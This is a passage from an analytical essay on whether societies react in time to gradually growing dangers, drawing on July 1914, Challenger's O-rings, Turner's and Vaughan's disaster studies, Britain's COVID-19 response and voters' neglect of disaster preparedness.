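But many historians dislike the metaphor. Gordon Martel wrote of the men who chose war, "They did not walk in their sleep," and Michael Epkenhans wants historians to drop the word "sleepwalkers". Mombauer reviews these replies in *Guilt or Responsibility*, including Gerd Krumeich's argument that Germany and Austria-Hungary gambled on a great war partly to find out whether Russia was ready to fight. The documents support the critics' view that leaders knew the risk. On 14 July, Berchtold told his emperor that they had to reckon with "the probability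 of war". Schuker (2015) goes further in *Old wine in new bottles*, arguing that German leaders launched the world war deliberately.

Mombauer, who also wrote the encyclopedia entry, places more of the responsibility on Vienna and Berlin than Clark does. She finds no consensus about blame, but reports broad agreement that the war was avoidable and that nobody in power wanted one on the scale that followed. Clark and most of his critics therefore disagree less than they seem to. The leaders knew they were risking a European war, but did not imagine one that would kill about ten million soldiers.

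If the critics are right, the leaders in Vienna and Berlin were gamblers more than sleepwalkers. This is a problem for the optimistic view, which assumes that people want to avoid a disaster they see coming. Some leaders in 1914 considered war less bad than decline. German generals expected that within a few years Russia would be too strong to defeat, and they preferred to fight while they thought they could win. They reacted forcefully to what they saw as an approaching danger, and their reaction helped cause a much greater one.

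### Three forms of sleepwalking

The dispute over the title of Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* is partly about what counts as sleepwalking. A society can fail to see a danger, see it but discount it, or see it clearly and be unable to stop, and all three happened in 1914.

The leaders of 1914 did not foresee how destructive the war would be. Krumeich thinks they would have acted differently had they known about Verdun and the Somme. Politicians in London were also preoccupied with Ireland. Margot Asquith, the prime minister's wife, wrote in her diary that on 30 July everyone was still talking about a possible civil war there.

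People explained away some of the available evidence. Russian machine guns had mown down Japanese infantry in 1904 and 1905, but military experts noted that the Japanese had won anyway and concluded that an attack needed more men and more determination. Clark recounts this in his London Review of Books review of Margaret MacMillan's history of the period. MacMillan also thinks that repeated international crises had a deadening effect, because statesmen who had muddled through before expected to do so again. The historian Holger Afflerbach likewise blames the war on carelessness caused by overconfidence. If they are right, a society that repeatedly pulls back from disaster may become less likely to do so the next time.

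By the end of July, some leaders could see the disaster but could not prevent it. Mulligan (2015), in *Germany's Blank Cheque to Austria-Hungary*, notes that the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, and the Kaiser tried and failed to amend their promise to Austria-Hungary once a wider war became probable. On 29 July, according to Manfried Rauchensteiner's *The First World War*, the chief of the German general staff told Bethmann Hollweg that mobilisation by Germany and Austria-Hungary would inevitably bring in France. Germany's only plan for a two-front war required a rapid attack in the west, so each day of talks while Russia prepared made the generals more anxious to begin.

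Bethmann Hollweg discounted the risk on 5 July, when he could still have withheld German support, and took it seriously when he had little power left to reduce it. Better information might have helped the people who could not imagine the Somme, but it would not have helped him much in the last week of July, when he needed more time or a promise he could take back.

### How organisations lose warnings

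A few dozen people made the decisions of July 1914. In a mining company or a space agency, thousands of people divide up the work, and many of them may know about a problem without anyone acting on it.

The British sociologist Barry Turner studied how this happens by reading the reports of public inquiries. *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (Turner, 1976) compares three disasters. In one, at Aberfan in 1966, a tip of coal waste slid onto a Welsh village school and killed 144 people, most of them children. Local council officials had written to the National Coal Board about the danger to the school three years earlier.

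In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), Turner called the time before a disaster the *incubation period*. At the start, people share certain beliefs about what is dangerous and take precautions to match. Then events that conflict with those beliefs pile up, but people overlook or misunderstand them. Eventually something nobody can ignore, such as a landslide or an explosion, reveals how much had already gone wrong.

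The retrospective *Barry Turner* lists four reasons why people miss these events. They hold rigid beliefs, which may lead them to concentrate on a lesser problem or dismiss complaints from outsiders. They struggle to handle information in complicated situations. They break safety rules and nobody minds, because the rules are outdated or unfamiliar. And they are reluctant to fear the worst. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Information Failures and Organizational Disasters* gives a more recent example of scattered information, the recall of millions of Firestone tyres, where nobody had enough of the facts to see the whole problem.

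Turner thought organisations coordinate their work partly by getting decision-makers to neglect the same kinds of things. A company in which everyone worried about everything would get little done. But when something they all neglect turns out to matter, nobody is looking at it, and the organisation has the time and resources to turn a small error into a large one.

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, pictured an organisation's daily work as moving around inside three limits. Past the first, the organisation runs out of money; past the second, the staff have more work than they can manage; past the third, accidents happen. Managers try to save money and workers try to save effort, and both tend to push the work towards the third limit. People notice extra costs and extra effort every day, but they often can't tell how close they are to an accident until they have one. Having several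 precautions makes the danger even harder to notice, because a worker who skips one usually sees nothing go wrong.

The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after leaving port with its bow doors open, and 193 people died. Crews were under pressure to leave quickly, and the captain could not see the doors from the bridge. Captains had asked for lights to show whether the doors were closed, but managers had rejected the request.

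### The O-rings on Challenger

The American sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how people can come to accept something that breaks their own standards. She calls this the *normalisation of deviance*. Her main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

The shuttle took off with the help of two solid-fuel boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built in segments. Two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick, sealed every joint between the segments. Hot gas was not supposed to reach the rings. On the second flight, in November 1981, it burned about a twentieth of an inch into one of them. NASA kept flying the shuttle. The ring had still sealed the joint, there was a second ring behind it, and the next few flights showed no such damage.

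After more erosion in early 1984, engineers tested how much of a ring could be lost before it stopped sealing. A ring still sealed with nearly a tenth of an inch missing, almost twice the worst damage they had found. They therefore classed erosion within that margin as an acceptable risk, although the design did not allow for any erosion. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, later objected to this reasoning. He argued that a part has a margin of safety if it can take more than its expected load without any damage, and that partial erosion meant something was happening that the engineers did not understand.

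The coldest launch up to then took place in January 1985. Gas got past the first ring in two joints and left soot behind it. Engineers suspected that cold had stiffened the rubber, but they thought such weather was too rare in Florida to worry about. Later that year, they found that gas had burned through the first ring in a booster's nozzle joint and damaged the backup ring. NASA then imposed a formal constraint on launches, but waived it before every flight.

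In *System Effects*, Vaughan describes the danger signals engineers saw as mixed, weak or routine. They were mixed because a flight with damage was often followed by one with less or none, which convinced engineers that they had fixed the problem. They were weak when the circumstances seemed too unusual to recur, as with the cold in January 1985. They became routine when erosion appeared so often that engineers took it as a sign that the boosters were behaving as predicted.

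Each decision also made sense in its setting. The shuttle was an experimental vehicle, and many of its parts behaved unexpectedly on every mission, so another anomaly did not stand out. NASA needed to keep to its schedule, partly to secure its yearly funding from Congress. It did halt flights for clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct to the main engine, but not for an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Nobody hid the erosion. Senior reviewers knew about it, but they relied on the project's own engineers to tell them how serious it was.

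On the evening before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until it was at least 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the joints on the coldest earlier flight. NASA managers pointed out that gas had also leaked past a ring in warm weather, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, some of whom by then saw the danger but could not stop the launch.

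In that discussion, they compared the temperatures of only the flights with damage and saw no clear pattern. All four launches below 65°F had damaged rings in the joints between booster segments, compared with three of the nineteen warmer launches whose boosters NASA had recovered. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest launches would all be among the seven with damage would have been about 1 in 250.

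The presidential commission mostly blamed managers, and suggested they had taken growing risks because they "got away with it the last time". Vaughan thinks replacing the managers could not have solved the problem, because people who followed the rules had produced it. After falling foam led to the loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, the investigation board found a very similar history. This supports Vaughan's explanation, but the evidence is not fully independent, because she worked on the board's staff.

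### Why gradual harm sets off no alarm

A feedback loop needs a trigger, and people who get used to a danger keep raising it. Let x be the danger and r the level that people have come to regard as normal. Suppose that r catches up with x according to

dr/dt = (x − r)/s,

where s measures how long people take to get used to a change. If the danger grows by a steady amount v each year, the gap between x and r settles at v × s. For example, if the danger grows by one unit a year and s is two years, the gap settles at two units, whether the danger itself has reached 5 or 50. People who act only when things look three units worse than normal will never act. If the danger grew five times as fast, the gap would head towards ten units, and they would soon respond.

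People who judge danger by what they are used to respond to how fast it is growing, not to how large it is. Under the overshoot rule, a slowly growing danger leaves more time to respond, but the extra time helps only if someone starts responding.

Gradual harm also spreads the risk over many decisions, none of which looks decisive. Suppose that each shuttle launch had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster. A manager deciding on one launch would weigh a certain delay against a 96% chance of success. Over 24 launches, however, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 62%. NASA launched 24 times without losing a shuttle before Challenger's last flight, but this record was weak evidence of safety. The chance of 24 straight successes is 38% if the risk is 1 in 25 and 79% if it is 1 in 100, so NASA could not tell from the record which of the two risks it faced.

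A limit set in advance can force people to make a decision. The 1985 launch constraint should have done that, but officials could waive it one flight at a time.

### What governments did with their warnings

The AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna argues in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020) that most of the world's institutions could have learned from earlier problems, acted on warning signs and agreed in time that COVID-19 was a serious danger, but did not. She wrote the piece to test the common hope that people will be able to do these things if AI transforms the world gradually.

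Governments had experience with SARS, an earlier coronavirus, but did not adapt its lessons to COVID-19, which people could spread without symptoms. Experts had warned of a coronavirus outbreak for years, and Western countries had at least a month to buy protective equipment and expand testing while the epidemic spread in China. Most did neither, although both were cheap compared with the danger. People were still calling the virus "just like the flu" in March 2020, and those who played it down often looked more prudent than those who wanted to act. She concludes that a gradual arrival of powerful AI may not be much safer than a sudden one unless institutions improve.

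Krakovna later added examples from the variants of the virus. Britain delayed a lockdown against the Alpha variant because politicians did not want to "cancel Christmas", although they knew that early lockdowns worked better. Canada and Britain banned travel from some countries to keep out Omicron when it was already spreading at home. But Krakovna had the impression that governments had generally acted faster against Omicron than against the original virus. This gave her some hope that institutions improve with practice, at least when a new warning resembles an old one, though the travel bans show that a faster reaction can still be useless.

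In the discussion of her post, one reader objected that the pandemic had produced too many new problems at once for the comparison with AI to hold. In an ordinary epidemic, a country short of masks can buy them from a country without the disease, but in 2020 every country wanted them. He expected the causes of AI failures to change less from one system to the next, which would give people longer to learn. Another reader replied that many of the failures in 2020 involved familiar problems. American regulators had delayed testing, and governments had waited about three weeks to lock down even though simple arithmetic showed that they needed to act quickly. The first reader accepted that this weakened his point.

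His argument about time holds up better. He estimated that most institutions had taken about two months to act. By the overshoot rule, that might still be fast enough for a danger that takes years to double. But he expected that AI might never produce a moment of crisis like March 2020, and without one institutions might not start to act at all. Krakovna, who was not very confident in the analogy overall, thought the years of poor preparation before 2020 were the better comparison for a slow danger.

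### The drifts that somebody caught

Believers in stabilising drag can reply that Turner and Vaughan chose their cases because those cases had ended badly. Inquiries into twenty disasters might find years of ignored warnings behind every one. Those reports would look the same whether forty organisations had been drifting towards disaster and half stopped in time, or 2,000 had been drifting and 99% stopped in time.

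Charles Perrow, a sociologist who believed that some accidents in complex technologies are inevitable, conceded in a passage quoted in *Barry Turner* that accident investigations examine "only systems that failed" and leave out similar systems that did not. The managers and engineers discussing Challenger's launch made the same mistake when they looked only at the flights with damaged O-rings. Investigators also know the outcome, so they can easily pick out the warnings that mattered from the many that did not. Turner himself cautioned against judging decision-makers too harshly with hindsight.

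Inquiries rarely examine organisations that catch a problem in time. NASA stopped shuttle flights to repair the cracked fuel duct, and no presidential commission followed. Similarly, the great powers went through two crises over Morocco, one over Bosnia and two Balkan wars between 1905 and 1913 without going to war with one another. Clark himself suggests in the London Review of Books that the war that began in 1914 may have been improbable.

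## What COVID-19 showed about the reaction

Almost every government in the world had to respond to COVID-19, so the evidence includes both countries that did well and countries that did badly. The pandemic also came in waves, so each society faced much the same danger several times within two years.

The two views lead to different predictions for 2020 and 2021. If societies dependably pull back, people should have cut their contacts sharply as deaths rose, even where no law required it, and by enough to stop the epidemic from growing. They should also have reacted sooner to the second wave than to the first, because they knew what was coming. If societies sleepwalk, governments should have acted late, the public should have ignored the rules or tired of them, and the second wave should have gone much like the first.

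If Martin's MNM effect is real, societies react strongly to each disaster but prepare little in between. Believers in this effect and believers in dependable drag would both have expected a forceful response by the end of spring 2020, but they would have disagreed about what would happen in the autumn.

### How strongly people reacted

In the United States, some counties ordered people to stay at home while neighbouring counties did not. In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, Goolsbee and Syverson (2020) used this difference to separate the effect of the orders from the effect of fear. They used mobile phone records to count visits to more than two million businesses, and compared similar businesses on either side of a county boundary within the same commuting zone, an area where people live and work. Customers on both sides read the same news and faced much the same epidemic, so any difference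 in their visits should mostly reflect the order.

Visits to businesses fell by about 60%, and legal orders accounted for only 7 of those 60 percentage points. People began staying away before the orders took effect, and did so more in counties with more deaths. Those who still went out moved from large, busy shops to quieter ones in the same trade. The orders did change where people spent money, for example by shifting it from restaurants to grocers. When states lifted the orders, visits recovered only modestly. NBER's *Consumers' Fear of Virus Outweighs Lockdown's Impact on Business* (2020), a summary of the research, concludes that lifting restrictions does little for the economy while people still fear infection.

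A fall in visits may understate the fall in risk. If 60% fewer people enter the same shops, the number of possible meetings between customers falls by 84%, because each remaining customer also has 60% fewer people to meet. But comparing neighbouring counties shows only what a local order added once everyone in the area was already frightened. The first lockdowns may have caused much of that fear, an effect the comparison leaves out.

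The economists did not conclude that lockdowns are useless. Syverson told Chicago Booth, his university's business school, that people take care only until the inconvenience outweighs the benefit to themselves. Because they don't fully consider the harm of infecting others, he sees a sound economic argument for restricting contact more than people would on their own.

Sweden relied on voluntary caution more than most of Europe did. It kept shops, restaurants and schools for younger children open, and its government mainly gave advice. According to an article quoted in *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks*, the worst fears about Sweden had been overblown because people took precautions without being ordered to, but the realistic alternative to a lockdown was "a slow, brutal, and uncontrolled spread" of the disease. Swedes' caution was enough to prevent an explosion of cases, but in 2020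 Sweden still had several times as many deaths per head as Denmark, Norway or Finland, all of which imposed stricter measures early on.

Martin thought Sweden's experience applied widely, and that by June 2020 the worst case for almost any country was an R of about 1.5. That is much better than an R of 3 but still dangerous. If one infection leads to the next after about six days, an epidemic with an R of 1.5 doubles every ten days and grows nearly eightfold in a month.

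Compliance was high in Britain at first, although government advisers had doubted that the public would obey a strict lockdown. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, the "Stay At Home" campaign was so simple and effective that it may have discouraged people who needed medical treatment from leaving home. Compliance later became harder to sustain. Rules varied between areas and between the four nations, many people could not tell advice from law, and the police sometimes found the rules practically impossible to enforce. Allegations that ministers and their advisers had broken the rules also damaged public confidence. These problems could have weakened compliance even among people who still feared the virus.

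How much credit lockdowns deserve depends partly on how cautious people would have been without them. Martin cites an estimate from Imperial College London that Europe's lockdowns had saved about three million lives by the early summer of 2020. If people would have stayed at home anyway once deaths rose, their own caution would have saved some of those lives without the law. This matters little to the question of whether societies pull back, since voluntary caution and lockdowns are both reactions to the danger, but it matters much more to a government deciding how much to leave to the public next time.

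### Did behaviour hold R near one?

In the spring of 2020 the blogger Scott Alexander noticed that the reproduction number had stayed "weirdly close to one" in the United States and across the world. He imagined a control system in which people went out when cases fell and stayed in when cases rose. Another blogger, Zvi Mowshowitz, argued that when a number is almost exactly on the line between growth and decline, we should suspect that something is holding it there. Martin, who quotes both, later added that the American reproduction number had moved above and below one over the summer, and interpreted this as one complete cycle of the system.

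Deaths are a better guide than confirmed cases here, because confirmed cases also rise when a country tests more people. In *Four Stylized Facts about COVID-19*, Atkeson, Kopecky and Zha (2024) estimated how quickly daily deaths were growing in many places. They found that the growth rate dropped rapidly from high levels worldwide during the first 30 days of the epidemic, then "fluctuated substantially" around zero. When the growth rate is zero, daily deaths are steady, which means that each infected person was infecting about one other a few weeks earlier.

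The three economists weakened their conclusions between the first draft and publication. In 2020 they wrote that growth rates hovered around zero or below everywhere after the first month, and that differences between places stayed small. In the published version, those differences shrank during the first ten days but remained large afterwards. Places shared a common tendency, but some could still do much better than others.

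The finding that growth stayed around zero is also less impressive than it sounds. If a country's daily deaths rise from 100 to 10,000 over 200 days, their average growth rate is only 2.3% a day, which means an R of about 1.15. So R can stay fairly close to one while an epidemic becomes a hundred times worse. Any epidemic that lasts many months must have an average growth rate near zero, because otherwise it would soon disappear or run out of people to infect.

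The sudden fall in the first month is much harder to explain without a change in behaviour. Surveys that Martin collected suggest only about 6% to 9% of people in Britain had caught the virus by the end of July 2020. Even if all of them were immune, that would have lowered R from 3 to about 2.7 at most. Nearly all the rest of the fall must have come from people changing their behaviour, whether or not they were ordered to.

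### A plateau with many deaths

A model that Joshua Weitz and colleagues published in the journal PNAS in 2020 shows what happens when people respond to the number of deaths they hear about. In it, awareness of deaths reduces transmission by the factor

1/(1 + (d/dc)^k).

Here d is the number of deaths a day, and dc is a tolerance level, the number of daily deaths at which people halve transmission. The exponent k measures how sharply they respond around that level. If k is small, their caution grows gradually as deaths rise, but if it is large, they do little until deaths approach dc and a great deal once deaths have passed it.

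While few people are immune, the reproduction number is

R = R0/(1 + (d/dc)^k).

Growth stops when R equals one, which requires (d/dc)^k to equal R0 − 1. The number of daily deaths at that point is therefore

d = dc × (R0 − 1)^(1/k).

The epidemic grows when deaths are below this number, because people are too relaxed, and shrinks when deaths are above it, because people are cautious enough. The table gives the resulting plateau as a multiple of the tolerance level.

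| Sharpness of response | R0 = 1.5 | R0 = 3 | R0 = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.5 dc | 2 dc | 7 dc |
| k = 2 | 0.7 dc | 1.4 dc | 2.6 dc |
| k = 4 | 0.8 dc | 1.2 dc | 1.6 dc |

With a sharp response, even a much more infectious virus raises the plateau only modestly. The number of daily deaths people will tolerate, dc, matters far more. A society whose dc is 100 has ten times as many deaths as one whose dc is 10, but R is one in both, so they can't be told apart by R alone.

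The society that tolerates more deaths still gives up about as much contact as the other. When R0 is 3, people must prevent two thirds of transmission to hold R at one, whatever the death rate. The more tolerant society has ten times as many deaths, and its only gains are a delay of a few weeks at the start before people cut contact and a slow build-up of immunity.

How slowly deaths fall depends on the disease. In a country of 60 million people where 1% of those infected die, with R0 at 3, k at 2 and dc at 100 deaths a day, the plateau begins at 141 deaths a day. After a year, about 50,000 people have died, but only about 8% of the population has caught the virus, and deaths have fallen only to 132 a day. At that pace, immunity alone would take about eight years to end the epidemic, because about two thirds of people would first have to catch the virus. If nobody had reacted, about 94% would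 have caught it, mostly within a few months, and more than 560,000 would have died.

If a vaccine arrives after a year, the reaction in this example has prevented about nine tenths of the deaths. Someone who believes in stabilising drag can reasonably call that a success, but someone who expects sleepwalking can reply that a society with a dc of 10 would have lost 5,000 people instead of 50,000 while giving up hardly any more contact.

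The same model casts doubt on Martin's claim that government planning simply adds to the MNM effect. Suppose that R is one and the government introduces contact tracing that prevents a fifth of the remaining transmission. R drops to 0.8 and deaths fall, but people then relax until R is back at one and deaths settle only about 16% below the old plateau. Most of the benefit is extra freedom, since people's own caution now has to prevent 58% of transmission instead of 67%. To save many more lives, the government must either persuade people not to relax or drive cases so low that it can trace nearly all of them.

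Real epidemics are rarely so steady. People learn of deaths about three weeks after the infections that caused them, so deaths overshoot the plateau at first and may then rise and fall around it. People may also get used to the deaths. If a daily toll that was shocking in April seems ordinary by October, dc has risen, and the plateau rises in proportion.

### What Britain could see

A society can respond only to the danger it knows about. *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (2023), by an Imperial College epidemiologist who sat on SAGE, describes how little Britain's advisers could see of the early epidemic. Until 25 February 2020, the country mostly tested people who had recently been to a high-risk area or met a confirmed patient. On 11 February, SAGE recorded that all eight of Britain's known patients had caught the virus overseas. Ferguson thought this was uninformative because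 the testing rules practically guaranteed it, and he feared it would make people complacent.

Ten days later he told Chris Whitty, the government's chief medical adviser, that they should act as though the virus was already spreading in the country until surveillance showed otherwise. On 25 February officials announced that they would test samples from patients at some GP practices and eight hospitals, whether or not the patients had travelled. They expected about 300 samples in the first week. By 4 March these tests had found several cases not linked to travel, which Ferguson remembers as the first definitive evidence that the virus was spreading in Britain.

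Even then, the records were poor. On 13 March the modellers had a list of 745 cases, but it gave the travel history of only 224 and did not say whether anyone reported since 9 March was in hospital. The day before, Ferguson had sent some of his staff to help the public health agency, and they had returned describing chaos. SAGE concluded on the 13th that its data were five to seven days old and that Britain had more cases than it had thought. If infections were doubling every 3.8 days, as Ferguson's team estimated, data that old would have shown an epidemic about 28% to 40% of its real size.

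Officials underestimated how fast the epidemic was growing, but perhaps by less than the case counts suggest. Confirmed cases rose from 319 on 9 March to 1,543 on 16 March, doubling about every three days. But the average number of daily tests rose from 1,956 to 5,255 between the first full week of March and the second, and more testing finds more cases. Ferguson therefore thinks the true doubling time was somewhat longer than three days. SAGE's earlier assumption of five to six days was still too long.

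Poor data is a weak excuse for Britain's early delay, because the government could have looked for the virus more widely in early February, as Ferguson urged. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry blames the delay on limited testing and weak surveillance, but also on a lack of urgency, misleading assurances from the health department, and a widespread belief that the country was well prepared. That belief was dangerous because it gave leaders a reason not to check.

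### What a week was worth

By 13 March 2020 it was clear that the epidemic could overwhelm hospitals. On 16 March the UK government advised people to keep their distance and households with symptoms to isolate, and on 23 March it ordered a lockdown. Heather Hallett, who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, accepts that the four governments had no choice by then, but says this was because of "their own acts and omissions". The Inquiry concluded that the lockdown should have begun a week earlier, and that if the advice had come sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter or even unnecessary.

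The Inquiry's estimate of 23,000 avoidable deaths in England's first wave is now disputed. The 48% reduction behind it came from Ferguson's evidence and from *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021). The Inquiry then subtracted the modelled deaths from the actual deaths.

In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics in Britain, criticised the executive summary for saying that modelling had "established" how many deaths an earlier lockdown would have prevented, when the answer depends on assumptions nobody can check directly. The regulator also asked Ferguson what he had modelled, and he confirmed that the calculation moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier. The 23,000 is therefore the estimated number of deaths that an earlier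 start to the whole response would have prevented, with voluntary measures beginning on 9 March and lockdown on 16 March.

This makes the 48% look low, because the slowdown after the advice of 16 March can no longer explain it. An epidemic that doubles every 3.8 days grows about 3.6-fold in a week, so starting everything a week earlier should prevent about 72% of the harm.

*Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* describes a separate simulation that came much closer to this. With the measures a week earlier, England would have had 74% fewer confirmed cases by 1 June and about 34,000 fewer deaths. People would also have spent 35 days in full lockdown instead of 69 before cases fell to the same level. Acting two weeks earlier would have prevented 93% of cases, which is consistent with each week of delay multiplying cases by the same amount. The two estimates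 of deaths prevented by acting a week earlier are both reasonable but differ by 11,000, and the Inquiry chose the lower one.

In a published reply, *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's secretary accepted that "established" was too definitive. The main report had said that an earlier lockdown "could have" saved that many lives. He maintained that Hallett's conclusion about timing drew on all the evidence before her and did not depend on one model.

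Two Oxford academics, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, dispute the estimate itself, not just its wording. They argue that scenarios are "what ifs" and that nobody can test how the public would have reacted to earlier restrictions, Johnston (2026) reports in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*. They also say the estimate combines the effect of the law with that of voluntary caution, which many people were already practising before 23 March. Their further objection, that the estimate did not come from a peer-reviewed study in a scientific journal, is hard to accept because Knock and colleagues published their model in *Science Translational Medicine*.

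Heneghan and Jefferson are right that the estimate cannot show how much difference a legal order alone would have made. Their argument is weaker as a defence of the government's timing, because ministers also decided when to give the advice. The claim that acting earlier would have achieved little is also about what might have happened, and is just as hard to test. Anyone who doubts that a week mattered has to believe that the epidemic was hardly growing in mid-March or that the measures hardly affected it.

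### The second time

Britain had far better information in the autumn of 2020 than in March. A national survey was testing random samples of the population, and Ferguson considers the country's surveillance system among the most comprehensive in the world. Ministers had also seen a lockdown work. If the slow response in March had come mainly from ignorance or inexperience, the next response should have been faster.

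On 4 July 2020, the UK government lifted most of England's restrictions, despite advice that this was high-risk. None of the UK's four governments planned much for a second wave. As cases rose in the autumn, the UK government relied on restrictions that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry considers too weak. The Inquiry concluded that a short "circuit breaker" lockdown in late September or early October might have shortened or avoided the national lockdown that England began on 5 November.

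In March the government took ten days to go from clear evidence of an emergency to a lockdown, but in the autumn it took five weeks, from the start of October to 5 November. The comparison is a little unfair, because the autumn epidemic grew more slowly. If cases were doubling every two weeks, they would have grown by about the same factor in those five weeks as in the ten days in March. So the government may have let cases multiply about as much each time, and used the slower growth in the autumn to put off the decision.

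Alpha, a more transmissible variant, spread rapidly in late 2020. The Inquiry considers its appearance "entirely foreseeable", but all four governments waited until infections reached critical levels and again saw no alternative to lockdown. Krakovna's explanation is that politicians did not want to cancel Christmas. This is consistent with a government that saw the danger but discounted it, a problem that better data would do little to fix.

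The governments did better in 2021. When Delta emerged in March, they postponed lifting some restrictions so that more people could get vaccinated first. But vaccines had also made waiting more attractive, because each week of restrictions now brought the end of the emergency closer. In 2020, ministers who imposed a lockdown could not promise when lockdowns would no longer be needed.

Omicron was less severe than earlier variants and most people were vaccinated, but it spread so widely that more than 30,000 people died with COVID-19 in the United Kingdom between November 2021 and June 2022. The governments had become quicker to learn, but they were also lucky. The Inquiry thinks the outcome would have been disastrous if Omicron had been as severe as earlier variants or the vaccines had been less effective.

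The second wave is therefore good evidence for Martin's narrower claim, but not for dependable drag. The reaction was forceful each time, but it came when hospitals were in danger, and there was little preparation in the months between, except on vaccines. Britain was able to approve one in December 2020 because researchers and companies had spent the year developing vaccines while the public's caution slowed the spread.

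### Why some places did better

The four nations of the United Kingdom had similar information about the autumn wave but responded at different speeds. Scotland quickly imposed strict local measures, and its cases grew slowly enough that it avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn. The Welsh Government received advice on 5 October that it needed further restrictions, and began a two-week "firebreak" on 23 October. Northern Ireland's ministers were divided, and chose four weeks of restrictions when their advisers wanted six.

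The UK's four governments made decisions in different ways, but four cases are too few to show which way works best. In Scotland a small group of ministers held most of the authority, whereas the Welsh cabinet discussed matters fully and usually reached a consensus. The UK government often sidelined its cabinet, but concentrating power in this way did not make it quick.

Martin expected countries with high social trust to do better because their people could more easily agree on how much danger they were in. He named Japan, Denmark and Sweden, which by mid-2020 had all done better than their official measures alone would suggest. But trust alone does not easily explain Sweden's record against its neighbours. Danes and Swedes both trusted their authorities, who asked them to do different things. A trusting public follows its government's advice more closely, which helps most when the advice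 is good.

Trust might also affect the tolerance level in the awareness model, since people who believe the official figures and care about strangers may start to act at a lower death rate. Deaths would then level off at a lower rate with R still at one, which may partly explain why countries with similar reproduction numbers had very different death tolls. Governments mattered too, especially those that used early restrictions to push R well below one instead of waiting for public alarm to lower it.

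### How far the case applies

Martin imagined the same response to viruses with an R0 of 1.5 to 2 or of 8, and his figures for lockdowns allow a rough estimate of the results. European lockdowns brought R down to between 0.6 and 0.8, which means they prevented 73% to 80% of transmission if R0 was 3. The same reduction would have brought R down to about 0.5 for a virus with an R0 of 2, and the outbreak would have shrunk quickly. For a virus with an R0 of 8, it would have left R between 1.6 and 2.1. Wuhan's measures, which brought R down to 0.4, would have left R slightly above 1 for that virus.

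The awareness model leaves out this limit, because in it people can keep reducing transmission for as long as deaths keep rising. In reality they still have to eat, care for the sick and keep the water running. If a society can prevent at most 80% of transmission, a virus with an R0 above 5 will keep spreading until many people are immune, however frightened they are. A more infectious virus usually spreads faster as well. If there are six days from one infection to the next, cases double every two days at an R0 of 8, so a ten-day delay multiplies them by 32. At an R0 of 3, the same delay multiplies them by about six.

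Jan Kulveit, who put aside research on AI to work on the pandemic, suggests in *Hinges and crises* (2022) that the lessons of COVID-19 could transfer to other risks if the crisis unfolds over weeks or years instead of seconds or hours, governments have some role, the risk is at least partly visible, and the general population is engaged in some way. He thinks the pandemic is a useful comparison for a gradual rise of powerful AI that governments are struggling to understand, but a poor one for an AI that escapes control within hours.

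Meeting Kulveit's four conditions makes a comparison fair but doesn't guarantee that a society will succeed. Britain met all four in the autumn of 2020 and still acted late. Where the conditions hold, Kulveit sees reasons for both hope and caution. Western countries closed their borders, paid large parts of the population to stay at home and put new kinds of vaccine into production, although many people would have dismissed some of these ideas a few months earlier. But he notes that people missed many other opportunities the crisis opened up, and thinks that those who want to use such moments should have proposals and experts ready beforehand.

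The last condition may be the hardest to meet. In March 2020 millions of people could lower the danger by staying at home, and many did so before their governments told them to. In July 1914, even if the public was frightened, it had no comparable way to slow the move toward war.

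## Whether one disaster leads to preparation for the next

People could react to COVID-19 within days because staying at home takes no preparation. Vaccine factories, trained contact tracers and treaties take years to put in place, so if stabilising drag appears only under immediate threat, it comes too late to produce them.

Those who believe in drag can reply that one disaster alarms people enough to prepare for the next. A smaller harm would then be a *warning shot*, revealing a larger danger while there is still time to act. Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford, asked in *Pandemic ethics* (2020) whether COVID-19 would be a warning shot or a dud. His example of a warning shot was the Cuban missile crisis, which led to a hotline between Moscow and Washington and a partial ban on nuclear tests. His example of a dud was the 1918 influenza, which killed far more people, but the public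 soon lost interest in it and nobody built monuments to the victims.

### What voters reward

Elected governments have little reason to prepare for disasters if voters don't reward them for it. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether American voters do. For the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, they matched each county's votes with its disaster damage and the federal disaster money it had received in the previous three years. They divided that money into relief after a disaster, such as payments for lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood defences and emergency planning. They compared each county with itself over time and allowed for national swings, so a county that always floods or always votes Republican would not distort the result.

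When disaster relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote. An extra vote cost roughly $27,000 in relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote, even when the projects were large or began and ended within one presidential term.

Voters were ignoring spending that prevented far more damage than it cost. Healy and Malhotra estimated that spending 1% more on preparedness over two terms reduced damage in the next term by about 0.105%. The extra spending came to $6.7 million and saved $49.4 million, or $7.37 per dollar spent. Flood defences keep working after that term, but they wear out, and the money could have earned interest elsewhere. Allowing 6% a year for wear and 4% for interest reduces the benefit by about a third for every four-year term that passes, including the first. The total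 benefit over all future terms is then about $15 per dollar spent.

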